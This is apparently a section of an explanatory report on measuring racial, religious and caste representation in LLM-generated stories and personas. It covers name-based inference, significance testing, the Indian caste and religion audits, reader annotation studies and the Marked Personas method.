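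Thresholds under-counted Black authors and generally over-counted White ones, because Black and White Americans share many names. Slaveholders imposed names on the people they enslaved, and families separated by sale often kept those names in the hope of finding one another. White Americans are more numerous, so they are usually the majority of people with a shared name, and a threshold then counts everyone with that name as White.

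An invented set of 100 characters, with 80 called Doris, 10 called Andy and 10 called Juan, shows how much the method matters. In the mortgage data that Kozlowski and colleagues list, 76.7% of people named Doris are White and 13.5% are Black, 53.2% of those named Andy are White and 38.8% are Asian, and 93.4% of those named Juan are Hispanic.

| Method | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian | Characters counted |
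|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional counting | 67.1% | 15.0% | 11.0% | 6.8% | 100 |
| Whole name to its largest group | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| Threshold of 70% | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 90 |
| Threshold of 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 |

If these were 100 real people from the population behind the mortgage data, about 11 would be Black, and only fractional counting would include them. Fractional counting is harder to defend for 100 invented characters. It gives Asian characters a ratio slightly above 1 and Black characters a ratio of about 0.8, although none of the three names belongs mostly to either group.

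Kozlowski and colleagues also had two people check 300 authors against their photographs and websites. Classifications of names as Asian were reliable at every threshold tested, but classifications as Black were often wrong or uncertain between 70% and 80% and became more reliable above 90%. The evidence for fractional counting itself is weaker, because the researchers had no self-reported race for the 1.6 million authors and judged the other methods against a fractional count of surnames. But thresholds produced similar errors in the census data, where the true composition is known.

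Cut-offs also cause problems in other fields. *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, a comparison of three commercial tools, warns that discarding low-confidence names disproportionately removes people from Asian countries.

Kozlowski and colleagues' advice conflicts with the story study on one point. They recommend using surnames and warn against first names, because their first-name data came from mortgage applicants, who are disproportionately White. But when characters are known only as Sarah or Juan, an auditor has to use first names. Switching to voter rolls removed most of the excess of White people, but the racial breakdown for each name still reflects who lives and votes in Florida.

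Auditors can also ignore names and count only the characters whose race the story states. This requires no guesswork and finds people whom a name count misses. One of the dreamcatcher teachers, for example, is a Native American called Dale. Almost no name in the collection belongs to Native Americans more than 10% of the time, so Dale probably adds less than a tenth of a character to the group's total. But most stories don't mention race, so this count would leave out nearly every Sarah, and every Maria whose origin the story doesn't mention.

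### Whether an invented character has a race

Researchers can in principle ask real people how they identify, but when there are too many people to ask, names are often all they have. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* infers origin and gender from authors' names for this reason, though it says self-identification is the more valid measure.

In *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) surveyed authors in sociology, economics and communication. They compared 19,924 scholars' descriptions of themselves with the output of four tools that infer race or ethnicity from names and four that infer gender. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024), a critical review of name-based inference, reports that the survey showed Filipino, Black, and Middle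 Eastern and North African scholars were misclassified 55–75% of the time, compared with less than 10% for White, Chinese and Korean scholars.

*What's in a Name?*, a post about the survey, points out that name-based inference works better for aggregates than for individuals. This favours fractional counting, which never labels an individual. But errors cancel in the aggregate only if the people counted under each name have the same racial mix as the people with that name in the reference table. For example, Asians are 5.0% of the census population in Kozlowski and colleagues' data but about a quarter of American scientific authors, so a scientist called Lee is more likely to be Asian than the census share for Lee suggests.

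Fictional characters can't be surveyed about their race. If a 100-word story gives only a student's name and her talent for history, it contains no fact about her race, so 83.1% cannot be the probability that this Sarah is White. Gautam and colleagues repeat a rule from a 1981 study of Israeli names that suggests a better reading, which is that inferences "must be to the givers of these names, not to their bearers". In a generated story, the giver is the language model. The finding that models seldom use names common among Latinos in power-neutral stories therefore holds whether or not any character has a race. Shieh and colleagues take a similar view, describing what they measure as identity from the models' perspective, to the extent that a model can be considered an author.

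Gautam and colleagues do not object to studying which ideas a model associates with a name. They call it only "marginally acceptable" to draw wider conclusions about bias from invented people, because the practice reinforces the belief that names reveal who people are, even though no real person is misidentified.

Representational harm also depends on what readers perceive. Someone who reads about John probably imagines a man of one race, or doesn't think about race at all. The share of voters with a given name who are White may differ from the share of readers who take a character with that name to be White. Sociologists have surveyed people about the race they associate with particular names, and a table built from those answers would reflect readers' perceptions better than voter rolls do. It would still hold only for one time and place. Andrea, for example, is usually a boy's name in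 Italy and a girl's name in Germany.

### Unnamed characters and repeated names

Shieh and colleagues found racial shares for 99.98% of the named characters, but many characters have no name. They prompted for one or two characters per story, a total of 850,000 roles across half a million stories, and counted 612,181 named characters. About 28% of the roles are therefore missing from the racial counts.

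Suppose 80% of the named characters count as White. The true share would be 85.6% if all the unnamed characters were White too, and 57.6%, slightly below the census figure, if none were. Both extremes are unlikely, but collecting more stories would not narrow the range between them.

Names are also unlikely to be missing at random, because a story about a doctor and a patient may name only the doctor. In one of ChatGPT 4's stories, the doctor is called James and the patient is an Inuit elder with no name. The name count adds 0.868 to the White total for James and omits the Indigenous character. The problem may be smaller for the representation ratio, which uses only power-neutral stories, because main characters are more likely to have names than patients or customers.

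More recent models also leave many characters unnamed. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models, using ordinary requests and seven methods meant to make names more varied. Of the 88,919 characters, 57,878 had proper names, 27,554 (31%) had no name or only a role such as "the detective", and 3,487 were named after something in the prompt, such as a phoenix.

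The share of characters with proper names depends heavily on the model and the instructions. With ordinary requests, 17% of the characters that Llama 3.3 70B identified in any way had proper names. When the researchers had it write the story with placeholders and fill in the names afterwards, 91% did. An auditor coding race by name could therefore have counted nearly all of these characters with the placeholder method, but few with ordinary requests.

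Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied how often models repeat names. They did not code race, but repetition affects racial counts too. With ordinary requests, a model's favourite name accounted for 20.9% of its named characters on average, and its five favourites for 45.5%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced 75 characters called Elias in about 200 stories. When one name is this common, its coding can shift the whole result. If two reference tables differ by 30 percentage points on the White share of a name that 20.9% of characters have, that difference alone changes the White share of the whole set by 6.3 points.

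Some of the names that models favour may not be in the tables, which can't give a racial make-up for a name that hardly anyone has. In English stories, only 52.2% of named characters had a first name on the researchers' list of names registered in the United States. Florida's rolls might match more, and the prompts may have encouraged fantasy by requiring each story to include five pictured or listed items.

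Attempts to reduce repetition can make this problem worse. When the researchers banned each model's 20 favourite names, the share of names on the American list fell to 20.2%, and new favourites such as Hemlock replaced the old ones. A more elaborate method had the model propose several sets of names and rejected any set containing an overused name. This reduced the chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%, while 43.7% of the English names were still on the list. More varied names do not necessarily represent more groups. If a model replaced Sarah with 50 different names that are all typical of White Americans, the presence count would hardly change.

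### A thousand answers to the same prompt

Repetition also affects how to interpret the significance tests. Shieh and colleagues treated each group's share as a binomial proportion, as if every character were an independent draw, and compared it with a fixed census figure. A model that answers 15 classroom prompts 1,000 times each produces up to 15,000 main characters, which gives a share near 19% a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Any Latino share below about 18.0% or above about 20.2% would then differ from the census figure of 19.1% at p < 0.001.

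This precision applies only to those 15 prompts. How far the result would change with other classroom prompts depends mainly on how many prompts there were:

Variance of the average ≈ (variance between prompts ÷ number of prompts) + (variance within prompts ÷ number of stories)

Suppose a group averages 10% of characters, but its share varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The table compares the standard error from a simple binomial calculation with the one from the formula.

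| Prompts | Answers to each | Total stories | Binomial standard error | Standard error for new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,000 | 15,000 | 0.24 points | 2.1 points |
| 15 | 10,000 | 150,000 | 0.08 points | 2.1 points |
| 150 | 100 | 15,000 | 0.24 points | 0.7 points |
| 1,500 | 10 | 15,000 | 0.24 points | 0.3 points |

Generating ten times as many stories from the same prompts would make the p-values far smaller but would add almost no information about other prompts. Spreading the original 15,000 stories over 1,500 prompts would cut the error to about a seventh of its original size.

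The 8 points are invented, but real differences between prompts can be large. In the count of nationalities, most of the Indian, Pakistani, Russian and Ukrainian characters came from one prompt, about a software developer's new employee. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite research in which originality varied more with the prompt than with the model. In their own data, showing the Qwen models the story ingredients as pictures instead of words cut the repetition of names by 42–90%. They ran each combination of model and method only once, so their confidence intervals leave out variation between runs.

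The formula assumes that the prompts are a random sample of some larger set. Shieh and colleagues chose their scenes for variety and worded every request for a short story in the same way, so their tests cannot show how the counts would change in longer stories or with differently worded requests. White characters exceeded their census share in all 15 combinations of model and domain. This consistency is better evidence than the p-values, and it gives some reason to expect an excess in other short stories by these models, though not one of the same size.

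## Census counts and readers' corrections of stories set in India

Stories about American students rarely state anyone's race, so researchers have to infer it from names. A story about an Indian wedding or funeral usually has better evidence of religion, because somebody chants, prays or visits a temple. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) used such details to count religious groups, and they also counted castes. Their study mainly counts who appears. *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is an audit of portrayal, in which people from 71 places in India marked whatever was wrong or out of place in stories set where they lived.

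### Coding religion and caste

Seth and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, for 500-word stories about birth, wedding and death rituals in Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Odisha and Rajasthan. They used half of the 7,200 stories to count religions. For the other half, which they used to count castes, the prompt added "mentioning the caste of the main participants, if and where relevant". Each half used three versions of the prompt:

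- The baseline version asked for a story in a fresh conversation.
- The "another" version included the stories the model had already written and asked for another one.
- The "different" version did the same but asked for a different one.

The researchers generated 100 stories in each half for every combination of ritual, state and version. They rejected blunter wording, such as asking for a story with another religion as the backdrop, because the model would simply have followed the instruction.

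The researchers coded all the stories by hand. They coded a story as Hindu if it included Vedic chants or the name of a Hindu god, and as Muslim if it included a mosque. They generally left out the roughly 8% of stories with no clear religion.

India has more than 3,000 castes, which are hereditary, ranked social groups. The government sorts people into four categories for its affirmative action programmes. Scheduled Castes (SC) are the groups once called "untouchable", many of whose members call themselves Dalits. Scheduled Tribes (ST) are tribal communities outside the caste system. Other Backward Classes (OBC) are middle castes that the government considers disadvantaged, and "General" covers everyone else. The researchers noted each caste named in a story and looked it up in central and state government lists. One story in the preprint by Seth and colleagues describes a birth celebration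 in the Dhobi (washermen's) caste, which Uttar Pradesh lists as a Scheduled Caste. Another mentions a "Dashkumar" caste, which the researchers coded as invented because it appears neither in the lists nor on the web. Invented castes accounted for 18.2% of caste names in Odisha and 2.4–4.9% in the other states.

The researchers then compared each set of 100 stories with the state's population, using a chi-squared test:

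χ² = sum over groups of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

In Rajasthan, 100 stories that matched the population would include 27 General, 42 OBC, 18 SC and 13 ST. The baseline birth stories had 70, 14, 8 and 9, which gives a χ² of about 94. With four groups, chance alone would produce a value above 16.3 one time in a thousand.

### Shares by state

The table gives each group's share of the population, followed by its share of the baseline stories, averaged over the three rituals.

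| State | General | OBC | SC | ST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 27% → 75% | 42% → 12% | 18% → 4% | 13% → 5% |
| Odisha | 15% → 47% | 46% → 31% | 17% → 11% | 22% → 9% |
| Tamil Nadu | 5% → 45% | 70% → 50% | 24% → 5% | 1% → 0% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 20% → 79% | 50% → 14% | 20% → 6% | 1% → 0% |

General castes are over-represented in every state, and Scheduled Castes have representation ratios of 0.2 to 0.6. The population figures for Uttar Pradesh add up to only 91%, but the General group's excess would still be 50 percentage points if all of the missing 9% belonged to it. The zeros for Scheduled Tribes in Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh are weak evidence of under-representation, because a group with a true share of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in a set of 100 stories.

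How often Scheduled Castes appear also varies with the ritual. Averaged over the four states, they appear in 12% of the baseline stories about death, 5% of those about birth and 2.5% of those about weddings. The caste system traditionally assigned some of these groups the task of handling the dead, which may explain the difference, although the researchers did not examine this.

Religion is even more lopsided. In eight of the 12 baseline sets, every story with an identifiable religion was Hindu, and Muslims never exceeded 1%. Muslims are 19% of the population of Uttar Pradesh, yet none of the wedding stories set there was about a Muslim wedding under any version of the prompt. If each story had a 19% chance of being about one, the chance of seeing none in 100 baseline stories would be less than one in a billion.

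Seth and colleagues write that the baseline prompt over-represents Hindus in every state and ritual, but their chart shows an exception in Odisha's death stories. The Hindu share there is 83%, compared with 94% of the population, and the rest are "Other", a category that includes tribal religions. Even this shortfall may come from the coding. Scheduled Tribes are 22% of Odisha's population, but only 6% of the state's people are not Hindu, so most tribal people must be counted as Hindu in the census. Their funerals may have been coded as "Other" in the stories.

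### How far the bias "sticks"

Seth and colleagues use "stickiness" to mean that the bias persists when the prompt asks for more variety, but they do not define a single number to measure it. The next table shows the General castes' share under the baseline, "another" and "different" prompts, in that order.

| State (General share of population) | Birth | Death | Wedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan (27%) | 70 → 16 → 27 | 78 → 7 → 12 | 78 → 23 → 24 |
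| Odisha (15%) | 50 → 11 → 27 | 39 → 9 → 3 | 51 → 15 → 18 |
| Tamil Nadu (5%) | 52 → 12 → 27 | 28 → 12 → 16 | 54 → 29 → 30 |
| Uttar Pradesh (20%) | 76 → 73 → 65 | 77 → 23 → 23 | 84 → 39 → 42 |

The researchers conclude that such nudges have limited and inconsistent effects. "Inconsistent" is fair, since some sets overshot the population figures and the birth stories from Uttar Pradesh hardly changed. "Limited" is harder to defend for caste. The General share, which is 17% in the population, fell in all 12 sets, from an average of 61% to 22% with "another" and 26% with "different". Scheduled Castes rose from 6.5% to about 14%, still short of their 20% of the population. "Different", supposedly the stronger word, brought the General share closer to the population figure than "another" did in only four of the 12 sets.

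The religious bias was much harder to reduce. Outside Odisha, the Hindu share never fell below 91%. The "another" prompts produced about 20 Muslim stories in 1,200, and the "different" prompts produced about one.

A statistical weakness of these comparisons is that the chi-squared test treats all 100 stories as independent, even though each new story depends on the earlier ones when the prompt contains them. An unusual story early in the sequence could influence many later ones, which might be why "another" had such different effects on births and deaths in Uttar Pradesh. The baseline figures do not have this problem, and they are also the best guide to what someone who asks for only one story will get.

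Seth and colleagues suggest that the model has a "winner-takes-all" tendency, turning a modest majority in its training text into near-total dominance. They argue that missing data cannot explain the near-absence of Muslims, because Wikipedia and similar sources contain plenty about Indian Muslims. That is plausible but unproven, because they had no access to the training data, and English-language writing about birth rituals in Rajasthan may itself be almost entirely Hindu. They also ran the model at a temperature of 1, where the software picks words in proportion to the model's probabilities, so any exaggeration of the majority must already be in those probabilities.

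### More variety without more detail

The largest shift came in Odisha's death stories. With the "different" prompt, 70% of the stories in the caste half were about Scheduled Tribes, more than three times their share of the population, and 97% of those in the religion half were coded "Other". A presence count would record a tribal majority, but the researchers found that the stories used the generic word "tribal" and named no specific tribes. Many portrayed death as a celebration with music and dancing. Odisha also had the most stories with invented rituals, 96 compared with 26 in Uttar Pradesh. The researchers suspected that the model was swapping identity labels in a template.

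Marriage between castes gave them another reason to suspect this. Only 2–14% of real marriages in the four states cross the lines between the General, OBC and SC groups, but such marriages were much more common in the stories. If the model picked each partner's caste independently, the expected rate would be:

Expected rate of inter-caste couples = sum over groups of p × (1 − p)

Here p is a group's share after leaving out Scheduled Tribes. With population shares, the formula gives 44–63%, which the researchers consider a good match for their results overall. The model's own shares fit the baseline stories better. General castes so dominate the wedding stories in Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh that random pairing would produce only about 19% and 25% inter-caste couples, compared with just over 50% in Tamil Nadu and Odisha. The observed rates follow the same order. The stories may therefore give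 too optimistic a picture of marriage across caste lines, partly because the model's pairings don't reflect how strongly caste affects whom people marry.

### Why caste is hard to count

The caste counts come from prompts that asked for caste, so they are not fully open-ended. They show which castes the model names when asked. The researchers did not code caste in the other 3,600 stories. Many ordinary stories never mention caste, and readers may assume a character in them belongs to a dominant caste.

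Surnames are an alternative, since many are associated with particular castes. Zaveri and Shah (2025), in *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 50 invented names of Indian workers in each of 128 occupational groups. They classified the surnames with Outkast, a tool based on about 140 million names from a government survey. Across nine broad occupational divisions, Scheduled Caste names made up at most 4% of any division, compared with 17.9% of Indian workers, and Scheduled Tribe names at most 1%, compared with 15.8%.

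Part of this gap may come from the method. Zaveri and Shah assigned each surname entirely to its most likely category, the same rule that can leave Black people out of counts based on American names. But the method can't explain the whole gap, because the same coding found 10–13% SC names and 9–11% ST names when the prompts named one of 641 districts. Those shares barely changed from district to district, although the real shares vary widely.

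Zaveri and Shah also tried asking explicitly for names from General, OBC, SC and ST castes. The marginalized groups then appeared more often, but their roles became more stereotyped, with a disproportionate share in occupations that require less education.

The four official categories are also very broad. In Tamil Nadu "General" includes Chettiars and Vellalars, and in Uttar Pradesh it includes Brahmins. A model could match all four shares while naming only one caste in each category. A caste may also be on a state's list but not on the central one, so its category can depend on which list is used. Small groups are at particular risk of miscoding, because a real caste that does not appear on the web would count as invented. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that minority castes are poorly documented, and that the five of them who grew up in India all identify as General caste.

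The population figures date from 2011, more than a decade before the model wrote the stories. Seth and colleagues describe the OBC shares as census data, but Chandramouli (2026) notes in *Before and after popping the caste question in Census* that the 2027 census is the first since independence to count castes other than Scheduled Castes and Tribes. The 2011 census therefore cannot have supplied an OBC share, and the General share cannot be calculated without one. The researchers also cite the Socio Economic and Caste Census, a separate survey. The comparisons for Scheduled Castes and Tribes are thus more reliable than those for the OBC and General groups, although the General excesses are so large that they would remain even if the population share were wrong by a sizeable amount.

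Better figures may take a while. Ranjan (2026) writes in *Census 2027* that door-to-door counting starts in most of the country on 25 January 2027. The Pioneer's *Census 2027 to collect caste details for first time* (2026) reports that the questionnaire will probably have no list of castes, and that enumerators will write down whatever people answer. Somebody will then have to sort the answers into categories. OBC is an administrative category, not a caste, as Sharma (2026) explains in *The OBC conundrum in India's Census 2027*. Baudh (2026) argues in *Census 2027 will count caste* that the OBC and General groups will remain invisible in the results.

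All the story counts come from one model, which newer models have replaced. For later models, there is evidence about stereotyping but not about how often different groups appear in stories. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tests whether models rely on stereotypes when a question only hints at a person's group. Among the open-weight models tested, caste had the highest average bias score of any attribute, at 0.60. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15. These scores don't measure how often either model would include a Dalit family in a wedding story.

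### A taxonomy from people who know the place

Bhagat and colleagues showed stories that GPT-4 wrote in English to nine people in focus groups and 15 in individual surveys. Each story was set in or near the reader's home region and was about a festival, a wedding, childhood or daily life. Participants highlighted whatever seemed wrong and explained why. The researchers grouped these comments into seven categories of "cultural misrepresentation".

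| Category | Example that a participant marked |
|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears a mundavalya, an ornament for the bride and groom |
| Unlikely scenario | The streets of Pune are decorated for one couple's wedding |
| Cliché | The smell of filter coffee wakes a South Indian household |
| Oversimplification | "Kolkata fish curry" stands in for any of the city's named dishes |
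| Factual error | A character visits a market in Guntur that does not exist |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | An aunt is called "phuphaji", which means an uncle |
| Logical error | The priest at a Hindu temple is called Father Thomas |

Only some of these are errors that could be checked in an encyclopedia. Many people in South India drink filter coffee, but the participant objected to it as a stock detail and added that many prefer tea. Another reader might not have objected.

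For the main study, the researchers recruited 108 annotators, all natives of the places they judged and native speakers of the languages they read. Six models wrote 540 stories of about 1,000 words in English and 13 Indian languages. The prompts named the annotator's city, town or village and covered subjects such as a local market, a wedding or a conflict between tradition and personal desire. After an hour of training, each annotator read five stories, highlighted passages, chose a category for each passage and explained why they had marked it. The annotators marked 2,925 passages, an average of 5.4 per story, with at least one in 88% of the stories.

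The 88% figure includes spelling mistakes, bad grammar and plot holes, so the share of stories with a cultural error is lower. Each story also had only one annotator, so we can't tell from the data whether a story was marked because it was bad or because its reader was strict. Nobody marked stories by human writers under the same instructions, so the figure does not show how much worse the models are than people. A novelist from Delhi writing about a village in Manipur might also have received several marks.

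### Results by language and model

Comparisons within the study are more informative. On average, stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56% more marked passages than stories in English, and stories in nine languages with less training text, including Odia, Urdu and Marathi, had about four times as many as those in English. Much of the increase was in linguistic errors. Cultural inaccuracies were more common in English, at 0.8 per story, compared with 0.7 in the first group and 0.4 in the second.

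Bhagat and colleagues attribute this fall to the stories having less cultural detail. They used GPT-4.1 to list each story's culturally specific items, such as foods, clothes and rituals. The median story had eight fewer of these in the first group of languages than in English, and 11 fewer in the second. A story with fewer such items has fewer details that could be wrong. The same problem affects comparisons between models.

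| Model | Marked passages per story | Cultural items per story | Items marked wrong | Relatability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Llama's stories have the fewest marked passages, but they also include the fewest cultural items, and the share of those items that is wrong is nearly twice Gemini's. Ranking models by errors per story would therefore favor Llama for including fewer cultural items.

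The median story set in a place with fewer than 100,000 people had one more marked passage than the median story set in a city of a million or more. Most of the increase was in cultural and factual errors.

To test whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge, the researchers turned the marked passages into 1,683 questions, such as which flower people traditionally offer to the goddess Kali. On average, the models answered 77% correctly in English and 60% in the Indian languages. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 76% of the English questions based on its own mistakes. Guessing inflates these scores somewhat, because 43% of the English questions were multiple choice or true/false. Even so, the models often had the right information but did not use it in their stories.

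### One ornament in both studies

The mundavalya that one TALES participant objected to also appears in a story that Seth and colleagues print as a coding example, in which a baby in Varanasi wears one at a ceremony called Annaprasana. The coders correctly listed the ornament among the details that identify the story as Hindu. But the TALES participant said it belongs on a bride or groom, so putting it on a baby would also be a cultural inaccuracy. The coding scheme covers invented rituals, but not errors in the clothes, food or participants of real ones.

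Suppose a model wrote 100 wedding stories set in Uttar Pradesh, 80 about Hindus, 19 about Muslims and one about another group, with castes in the right proportions. The stories would pass the chi-squared test. But if the families in all 19 Muslim stories attended a mosque and then married the couple with Hindu rites, a Muslim reader from Lucknow would notice the mistake at once. Coders might mark some of these stories as uncertain, but the counts would not show what was wrong.

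If all 100 stories were about Brahmin weddings, with every rite, dish and kinship term correct, an annotator would have nothing to highlight, because the seven categories apply only to passages in the stories. Five stories without a Muslim family would not look odd either in a state where four-fifths of people are Hindu.

The 540 TALES stories could have supported both kinds of measurement, since most of the prompts gave a place and left the characters' religion and caste to the model. Bhagat and colleagues did not count the characters by religion or caste. They invited annotators to state their own religion but did not ask for their caste, and they report neither, so their results cannot show whether Dalit or Muslim annotators marked different passages from the others.

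## Audits that name the group and examine the wording

The readers who marked up stories about their home towns worked with whatever characters the models produced. Other auditors name the group in the prompt, collect equal numbers of texts about each group and compare the wording. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) introduced a method for this that later researchers have used.

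"Marked Personas" (Cheng et al., 2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate personas, which are short portraits of an imagined individual. One prompt was "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered 15 groups, combining five racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and White) with three genders (man, woman and nonbinary person). Each model answered six differently worded prompts 15 times for each group, producing 90 personas per group from each model and 2,700 in all.

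### How the marked-words statistic works

Linguists call a word form "marked" when it has something added, such as the "s" in "cats". They have extended the idea to people, because American writers often mention a person's race only when the person is not White. Cheng and colleagues treated "White" and "man" as the unmarked categories and looked for words that distinguished the other groups from these.

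Dividing one group's count of a word by another's fails when the second count is zero, as happened with the role ratios for names such as Ahmed. Cheng and colleagues therefore used a statistic that Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn developed in *Fightin' Words* (2008) to study the language of political conflict. It adds the word's count in a background collection, called the prior, to both groups' counts. In *Marked Personas*, the prior is the other personas in the dataset.

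a = uses in the group's texts + uses in the prior

b = uses in the comparison texts + uses in the prior

z = (ln[a ÷ (A − a)] − ln[b ÷ (B − b)]) ÷ √(1/a + 1/b)

A and B are the total word counts of the two sets, each with the size of the prior added. The numerator measures how much more often the group's texts use the word, and the denominator how uncertain that difference is. A word counts as marked if z is above 1.96, the usual 5% threshold.

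In the invented example below, each set of texts has 10,000 words and the prior has 100,000.

| Word | Group's texts | Comparison texts | Prior | z without the prior | z with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| resilient | 40 | 5 | 50 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| lighthouse | 3 | 0 | 6 | undefined | 0.8 |
| the | 500 | 450 | 5,000 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| work | 12 | 60 | 400 | −5.1 | −1.6 |

For "resilient", a is 40 + 50 = 90 and b is 5 + 50 = 55. The difference in log-odds is about 0.49 and its standard error is 0.17, so z is 2.9 and the word is marked. "Lighthouse" no longer produces an infinite ratio, and its three uses are too few for it to be marked.

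In the last row, the comparison group's texts mention work five times as often, but the word is so common in the prior that the difference falls short of the threshold. With a large prior, the statistic readily finds words concentrated in one group's portrayals but often misses everyday words that those portrayals lack. The published lists also contain only the words that appear more often in a group's portrayals, so a researcher has to look separately for what is missing.

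To count as marked for a group defined by both race and gender, a word has to pass two tests. For Black women, it must distinguish their personas from those of White people and also from those of men. Since each test covers a whole vocabulary, some words will pass by chance. Cheng and colleagues checked their lists against two other methods, which produced many of the same words. One was a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into categories. It assigned GPT-4's personas to the right group about 96% of the time, even after the researchers had removed pronouns and explicit references to race and gender.

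### Marked words and human portraits

The marked words for White personas included "blond", "hazel" and "freckles". For Black personas they included "strength" and "resilience", for Asian women "petite" and "delicate", and for Latina women "vibrant" and "curvaceous". "Religious" was a marked word for Middle Eastern personas. Several groups' lists included "heritage" or "culture", but the list for White personas included neither.

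Cheng and colleagues also generated 30 stories about each of the 15 groups. Apart from explicit descriptors, the only marked words for the unmarked groups were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop". Stories about Asian characters stood out for mentioning martial arts, and stories about women of colour stood out for words such as "determined" and "dreams".

None of this shows whether a person given the same instruction would have written anything different. For Black and White personas, the researchers could compare the generated portraits with human ones from an earlier study, in which Black and White Americans had described themselves and had also imagined belonging to the other race. Cheng and colleagues calculated what percentage of the words in each portrait came from published lists of traits that Americans stereotypically attribute to each race. The percentage was higher in the generated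 portraits than in the human ones.

This result depends on the word lists, which are flawed. The generated Black personas contained only the flattering or neutral words on the list, such as "tall" and "athletic", while the human-written ones contained a wider range. GPT-3.5 also used more of the stereotypically Black words for White people than for Black people, because it described everyone as tall and athletic. The lists also miss phrases that are not single traits, such as GPT-4's description of a Black woman's hair as a crown handed down by generations of strong women. The marked words method needs no fixed list, but Cheng and colleagues used it to compare generated texts with each other, not with texts written by people.

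### How praise can stereotype

Almost everything in these personas is pleasant. GPT-4's personas averaged 0.83 and GPT-3.5's averaged 0.93 on an automatic measure of sentiment that runs from −1 to +1. None of the top marked words had a negative score, and a filter for insults would not have flagged any of them.

The problem is that different groups receive different compliments. "Resilient" and "resilience" occur mainly in portraits of Black women and other women of colour. Resilience implies hardship, so a model that repeatedly praises one group for it also portrays that group's lives as hard. Cheng and colleagues cite psychological research that links the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to distress and poor health among the women expected to live up to it.

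A compliment can also suggest that a quality is unexpected. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was a marked word only for women. The philosopher Paul Grice held that listeners assume a remark is relevant. If so, calling only women independent implies that their independence is notable. Developers therefore can't remove a stereotype just by substituting its opposite. Cheng and colleagues suspect that some of these words result from OpenAI's attempts to reduce bias, but they couldn't check.

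Not every marked word is a stereotype, however. "Freckles" and "coily" describe real features that are more common in some groups than in others, and any description of someone's appearance has to mention some features. The statistic identifies differences in wording, but deciding that "petite" is harmful and "freckles" is not requires an argument about history. Cheng and colleagues draw theirs from scholarship on how Western media have portrayed Asian women.

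### Personas matched to real people

A stronger human comparison would cover more groups and give the model the same information as the person it imitates. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *A Tale of Two Identities*, first posted in 2025. They recruited 141 Americans to answer six questions about themselves, including questions about their average day and the values that guided their decisions. The survey's introduction did not mention AI. After discarding answers that looked copied or machine-written, they kept 756 answers from 126 people.

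They then had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer the same questions while posing as each of the 126 people. The shortest version of the prompt gave only the person's race. The second added age, the third added gender, and the fourth added occupation, nationality and relationship status. With three models and four prompt versions, this made 126 × 3 × 4 = 1,512 personas.

The next table gives some of the marked words, with White personas as the comparison, and a score for how much the texts about each group vary. The scores come from the race-only prompts.

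| Group | Marked words, models | Marked words, people | Diversity, models | Diversity, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | (comparison group) | (comparison group) | 1.684 | 1.917 |
| Black | atlanta, resilience, jazz | analytical, career, tech | 1.388 | 1.878 |
| Hispanic or Latino | abuela, salsa, roots | science, god, design | 1.190 | 1.974 |
| Asian | immigrant, kimchi, heritage | math, anime, patient | 1.110 | 1.857 |
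| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, elders, land | business, festival, native | 1.101 | 1.905 |

The models' words mostly concern ancestry, food and music, while the participants' words more often concern jobs and interests. The participants' answers also differ by group and include words that fit a stereotype, such as "math". But each group had only 21 to 28 participants, so one participant who likes anime could have put "anime" on the list.

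To measure diversity, the researchers used a program that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then averaged the distance between all possible pairs:

Diversity = average over all pairs of (1 − cosine similarity)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the program represents two texts as having the same meaning, and lower when they are less similar. An average of these similarities can't be much above 1, yet every published score is, so the researchers must have rescaled the numbers or used a different formula. The order of the scores is still informative. In the models' texts, White personas are the most varied. In the participants' texts, all the groups have similar scores, and the Hispanic participants score highest.

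Part of the gap between models and people comes from the study's design. The 26 Asian participants had different ages, jobs and families, but the race-only prompt gave the model the same description 26 times. Adding the other details raised the models' overall score only a little, from 1.621 to 1.713, compared with 1.910 for the participants. Repeated prompts also can't explain the gap between White and other personas, because the prompts for White personas were repeated too.

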